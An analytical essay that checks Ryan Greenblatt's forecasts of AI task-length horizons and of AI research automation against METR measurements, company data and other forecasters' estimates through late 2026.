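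The second forecast column is the fair comparison because it uses the same tasks as the record. By that measure, Greenblatt's forecast was right for November 2025 but too low for February 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and includes METR's March correction to its curve-fitting. The January figures for GPT‑5 and Opus 4.5 predate that correction. At the rate Greenblatt forecast, the horizon would have taken almost four more months to reach 12 hours. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result doesn't rule out his forecast of 7.5 hours.

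METR's next update is stronger evidence against him. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months). If the horizon had grown at that rate since GPT‑5, it would have been about 70 hours by the time of the update, roughly three times what he forecast, and would pass 80 hours in December 2026. At the rate he forecast, it would pass 80 hours in September 2027 from the revised starting point, or at the end of 2027 from the original one. The recent pace is much closer to the 96-day doubling time in the scenario he gave a 25% chance.

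Other forecasters were also too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March she expected more than 100 hours.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

After the January revision, METR had only 31 tasks estimated to take people 8 hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

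The tests were also running short of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra counted 19 software tasks of more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent succeeds on most of the long tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at Greenblatt's rate. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

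The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error that affects all the tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

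Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the straight line in METR's equation. They replaced log₂ *t* with a single flexible curve fitted to the results of all 26 AI models in the data. They found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

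They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. GPT‑5 was already past the flat stretch when Greenblatt made his forecast, so the finding barely affects comparisons from that point on. It matters more for the history he extrapolated from, because some of the doublings between GPT‑4 and the first reasoning models took less improvement than they seemed to. They also warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks longer than those METR had. Another flat stretch at, say, 50 to 500 hours would make horizons rise sharply without much change in what the models could do.

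### Software that is easy to check

Greenblatt's largest error concerned software projects that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check, such as writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. He had expected the 50% horizon to be about 4 times longer on these projects than on METR's tasks. In April 2026, he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that it seemed to be about 20 times longer, and that a factor well above 100 was plausible.

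Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 240 hours, or six working weeks. That fits the lower end of his estimate for March 2026, which ranged from a month to several years.

He attributes this to the AI's ability to write its own tests. It builds a test suite, runs its program against it, fixes whatever fails and repeats, for as long as someone pays for the computing. It can usually recover from a bad early decision because a later test exposes it. Several AIs can write tests separately to reduce the chance that the tests themselves are wrong. Once a model recovers from its mistakes reliably enough, a longer project mainly needs more rounds of the same process, so each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. Tasks that are easy to check also help in training, because companies can use them for RL.

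He tried this on two projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. With an hour or two of written guidance from him and some later nudging, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was poor in both projects. On a hard AI research task that was easy to check, the AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

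These are one person's trials, and he withheld the details of the tasks. But other developers had similar results. Cotra cites a browser and a C compiler that AI agents wrote, each of which would take a person many weeks or months.

Greenblatt forecast that at the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on such projects, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The 50% forecast will be hard to check, since nobody can time a representative group of programmers on projects that take decades.

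He also thought that AI judgement was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, and METR's November update supports this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

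### Work inside AI companies

Most work at an AI company is messier than METR's tasks. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks was a half to a third of METR's figure, and he saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Seven months later the writer Ramez Naam estimated a far larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

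Naam also compared the companies' data with the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026. He estimated that model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI had made a more impressive-sounding claim in September, when *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI post in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier", measured how often agents succeed. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed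 at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. These results are compatible with the September claim, because agents can do some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take hours.

One of three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for his comparison. He had no METR measurements for the newest models, so he converted their index scores into horizons. The conversion seems to overstate the best model's horizon. GPT‑5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, doubling every 110 days, would have reached only about 5 hours by September, or 7.5 hours if the revised tasks raise the 80% figure as much as they raised the 50% one. That is roughly 25 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, not 133 times.

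Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain part of the 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the 33 and 41, for which Naam matched each company's data to its own models.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Some requests inside a company may be impossible for any agent, perhaps because they're badly specified or depend on something the agent can't reach. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On GPT‑5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore produce much of the gap that Naam found at 80%.

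The 50% horizon is a fairer test of Greenblatt's claim, both for this reason and because he made the claim about 50%. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies an internal 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR had already measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, which is five or six times as long. Extrapolating from that with METR's latest doubling time gives 70 hours, about 30 times as long. Greenblatt's factor of 2 or 3 therefore looks too small. Part of the difference may arise because METR times outsiders, who need longer than a company's own researchers would for the same work.

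Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, Greenblatt will have been wrong about the growth of the gap as well as its size. But four months of data from one company is too little to settle the question.

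## When did he expect AI research to be fully automated?

In 2025, Greenblatt pushed back his forecast for when AI research would be fully automated, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again. He defines full automation as the point at which a leading company could dismiss all its human AI researchers and engineers and its AI progress would slow by only about 5%. In April 2026 he put the chance of this by the end of 2028 at about 26%, almost the same as his estimate at the start of 2025.

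His April post for Redwood Research also forecasts AI research parity, a weaker milestone that he borrowed from Cotra. A company reaches parity when it would be better off losing the people who do its AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. At that point the AIs are worth more to the company than those people are, but losing them would still slow it down.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Chance by the start of 2029 | Longer-range forecast |
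|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, as he recalled it that August | Full automation | 25% | 50% by the start of 2033 |
| August 2025 | Full automation | 15% | 45% by the start of 2033 |
| April 2026 | Full automation | about 26% | – |
| April 2026 | Research parity | 30% | 50% by early 2031 |

Comparing the 15% with the 30% would exaggerate his change of mind, because they refer to different milestones.

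Later in 2025, he gave dates for another level of automation, at which AI speeds up AI research as much as if employees worked 10x faster. He put a 25% chance on reaching it by January 2029 and 50% by January 2032. His dates for full automation at the time were 18 months to two years later, with a 25% chance by July 2030 and 50% by January 2034.

### His reasoning in August 2025

AI progress in 2025 sped up less than Greenblatt had thought possible, and on 20 August he lowered his forecast. He argued that AI would have to pass several milestones in turn and was unlikely to pass them all by the start of 2029.

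The first step was 80% success on month-long tasks, which Greenblatt gave only a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2028. Next, AIs would have to take over research engineering completely. He thought this would take about two more years, and probably more than one, even with AIs speeding up the work. Full automation of AI research might then take another 3 to 18 months.

At the 170-day doubling time he expected, AIs would reach the first milestone in August 2029. Adding two years and then 3 to 18 months gives a date between November 2031 and February 2033. His median was a little after the start of 2033. A median this late makes sense if any step could take far longer than expected, because the median total time is then longer than the sum of the steps' medians. Greenblatt made this point about his 2026 forecasts.

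The same steps give slightly less than 15% for the start of 2029. He thought AIs were unlikely to get from the first milestone to full automation within a year. If "unlikely" means less than 50%, the chance by this route is below 12.5%. The rest presumably comes from faster routes, such as a breakthrough during 2028 that lets AI pass all the milestones at once.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Greenblatt about the first two steps. Kokotajlo thought there was about a 35% chance that each doubling of task length would come more easily than the last, by enough to make the average doubling before the first milestone twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend. Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. He argued that a steady exponential still fit the data well, and that even people seem to need new skills to move from week-long tasks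 to months-long ones. He expected AIs to acquire that kind of generality later than people do. He also thought the gap between month-long benchmark tasks and automated research engineering was larger than Kokotajlo did.

Later evidence has moved towards Kokotajlo's view on the first point. METR's latest doubling time of 110 days is between Greenblatt's 170 and the 85 that Kokotajlo considered a serious possibility. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that growth on easily checked software projects had become faster than exponential somewhat earlier than he had expected. The second point remains untested because AIs have not reached the first milestone.

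### Why he changed his mind in 2026

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above what Greenblatt had predicted. He thought this meant little by itself, but then Opus 4.6 beat his revised expectations too. He had thought progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025, when companies had collected some easy gains from RL and let models spend more on each task. By April he expected it to be faster.

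He also raised his estimate of AIs' general ability because they could now complete large software projects. But he didn't think this skill would transfer directly to AI research, where checking a result often requires an expensive experiment and someone has to choose the idea and interpret the outcome. AIs' judgement was improving slowly, which he thought might be because it depends on pretraining. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, AIs could do chunks of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, and bad judgement was the biggest obstacle.

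One of his arguments suggests that poor judgement might matter less than this implies. As he understood it, a lot of AI progress comes from fairly unremarkable research. If so, AIs that worked like very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a company considerably while people supplied the ideas.

### How much speed-up he expected

Greenblatt made two statements about this speed-up that outsiders can check long before full automation. In November 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* responded to Anthropic's official prediction that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt inferred that such systems could automate AI research, and he gave them about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He expected AIs by then to make research engineering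 at leading companies perhaps 2x faster, and to usually succeed at tasks that would take one of the company's engineers a full working day.

He also described what would have to happen for Anthropic to be right. By September 2026, research engineers would work about 5x faster, and AIs would succeed at most engineering tasks that take people many months. AIs would take over research engineering by December and all AI research by February 2027. He thought progress this fast would probably need the kind of breakthrough that happens about once a decade.

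The second statement concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, reported a fourfold productivity gain without making clear what had been measured. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On the most straightforward reading, AI helped as much as if every technical employee could do all their work, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. If he believed that, his median for research parity would move from five years away to about two and a half. His own guess for the gain was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone.

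A fourfold gain on employees' current tasks would be much less impressive, because people with AI help take on low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic may have measured something closer to this. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

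Greenblatt used a simple formula to convert faster work into faster AI progress. If employees work *L* times faster and have *C* times as much compute for experiments, then

speed of algorithmic progress = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

He attributed about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which don't grow faster when employees work faster. With *L* = 4 and no extra compute, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast, and AI progress overall speeds up by about 1.75x. Doubling the overall rate would take *L* = 5.3. That figure depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with which doubling would take a labour speed-up of about 21x or 3.7x, respectively.

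His own guess of 1.55x implies that overall progress is only about 1.2x as fast as it would be without AI. This is within the 1.15x to 1.3x range he had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a much larger speed-up. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer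 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Its scores have risen 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5x to 2.8x, and other analyses give 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9x probably overstates the acceleration.

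METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and said that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. Greenblatt has since joined METR, so his employer now produces much of the data used here to judge his forecasts, although in this case its findings count against his forecast.

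### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than 2x. Part of the progress comes from training compute, which AI assistance doesn't make grow faster, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. She uses a range of 2x to 3x. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the labour speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4x to 9x.

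She raises this to perhaps 10x because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x, which she finds surprisingly close. But self-reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

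Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, so her reasoning unsurprisingly resembles his. The labour speed-up would be smaller if Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew faster than before, or if AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, allow for the second possibility. They combine METR's estimates into a speed-up of about 1.7x from AI alone, since 80% of the extra 0.9x is about 0.7x. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x speed-up requires a labour speed-up of about 3.7x. His formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the true figure could be higher.

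| Labour speed-up | Overall AI progress, by Greenblatt's formula | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.2x | Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 |
| 3.7x | 1.7x | AI's share of METR's estimate |
| 4x | 1.75x | Anthropic's productivity figure, taken literally |
| 5.3x | 2x | Needed to double AI progress |

If METR's estimate of a 3.7x overall labour speed-up is right, Greenblatt was too cautious. He expected 2x for research engineering, which he thought AI helped more than other work. METR's figure is closer to the 5x in the timeline he had sketched for Anthropic and considered very unlikely. But the other half of that timeline has not come true. OpenAI's agents were completing only about half of research tasks that take people two to four hours, so even his own expectation of success on full-day tasks looks optimistic, at least for OpenAI.

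METR's lower estimates would fit his forecast better. If the right figure is 1.4x and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI has sped up progress by about 1.3x, the top of the range he expected for 2026. This would require a labour speed-up of only about 2x.

### Google DeepMind and the limits of compute

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The report fits Greenblatt's view that AI can do a great deal of engineering before the pace of progress changes much. But AI's effect on DeepMind's progress may also be changing. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu,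 one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

So Anthropic may be an exception, which could also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4x when it includes other developers.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's study strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. He thinks this is evidence against the idea that extra research labour is almost useless without extra compute, but little evidence about a more moderate bottleneck, in which compute limits progress to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would have to wait for larger training runs to benefit from them.

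METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months but was not very confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Greenblatt had already assumed in his forecasts that growth in compute would slow around the end of the decade. If AI takes over most research before then, the slowdown will delay full automation less than he expected.

### Forecasts after the study

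The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It is closer to Greenblatt's parity than to his full automation, but somewhat harder to reach than parity because the comparison is with the best researchers. Even so, their new date is more than three years earlier than his median for parity.

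They reach this forecast in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gives a date in the second half of 2027, and extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match a 1.7x speed-up, the median is February 2027. But the model had fitted badly, since in August even Kokotajlo's version put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. METR's study was the largest influence on the new forecasts, so the forecasts share its uncertainty about what caused the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also moved his forecast earlier but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

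Greenblatt does not appear to have published a new date since September 2026. In his April reply to Anthropic, he wrote that a 4x labour speed-up would put his median for parity about two and a half years away. METR's central estimate implies a speed-up of nearly 4x, so his reasoning would suggest a median around spring 2029, counting from November 2026. That is almost two years earlier than the median he gave in April.
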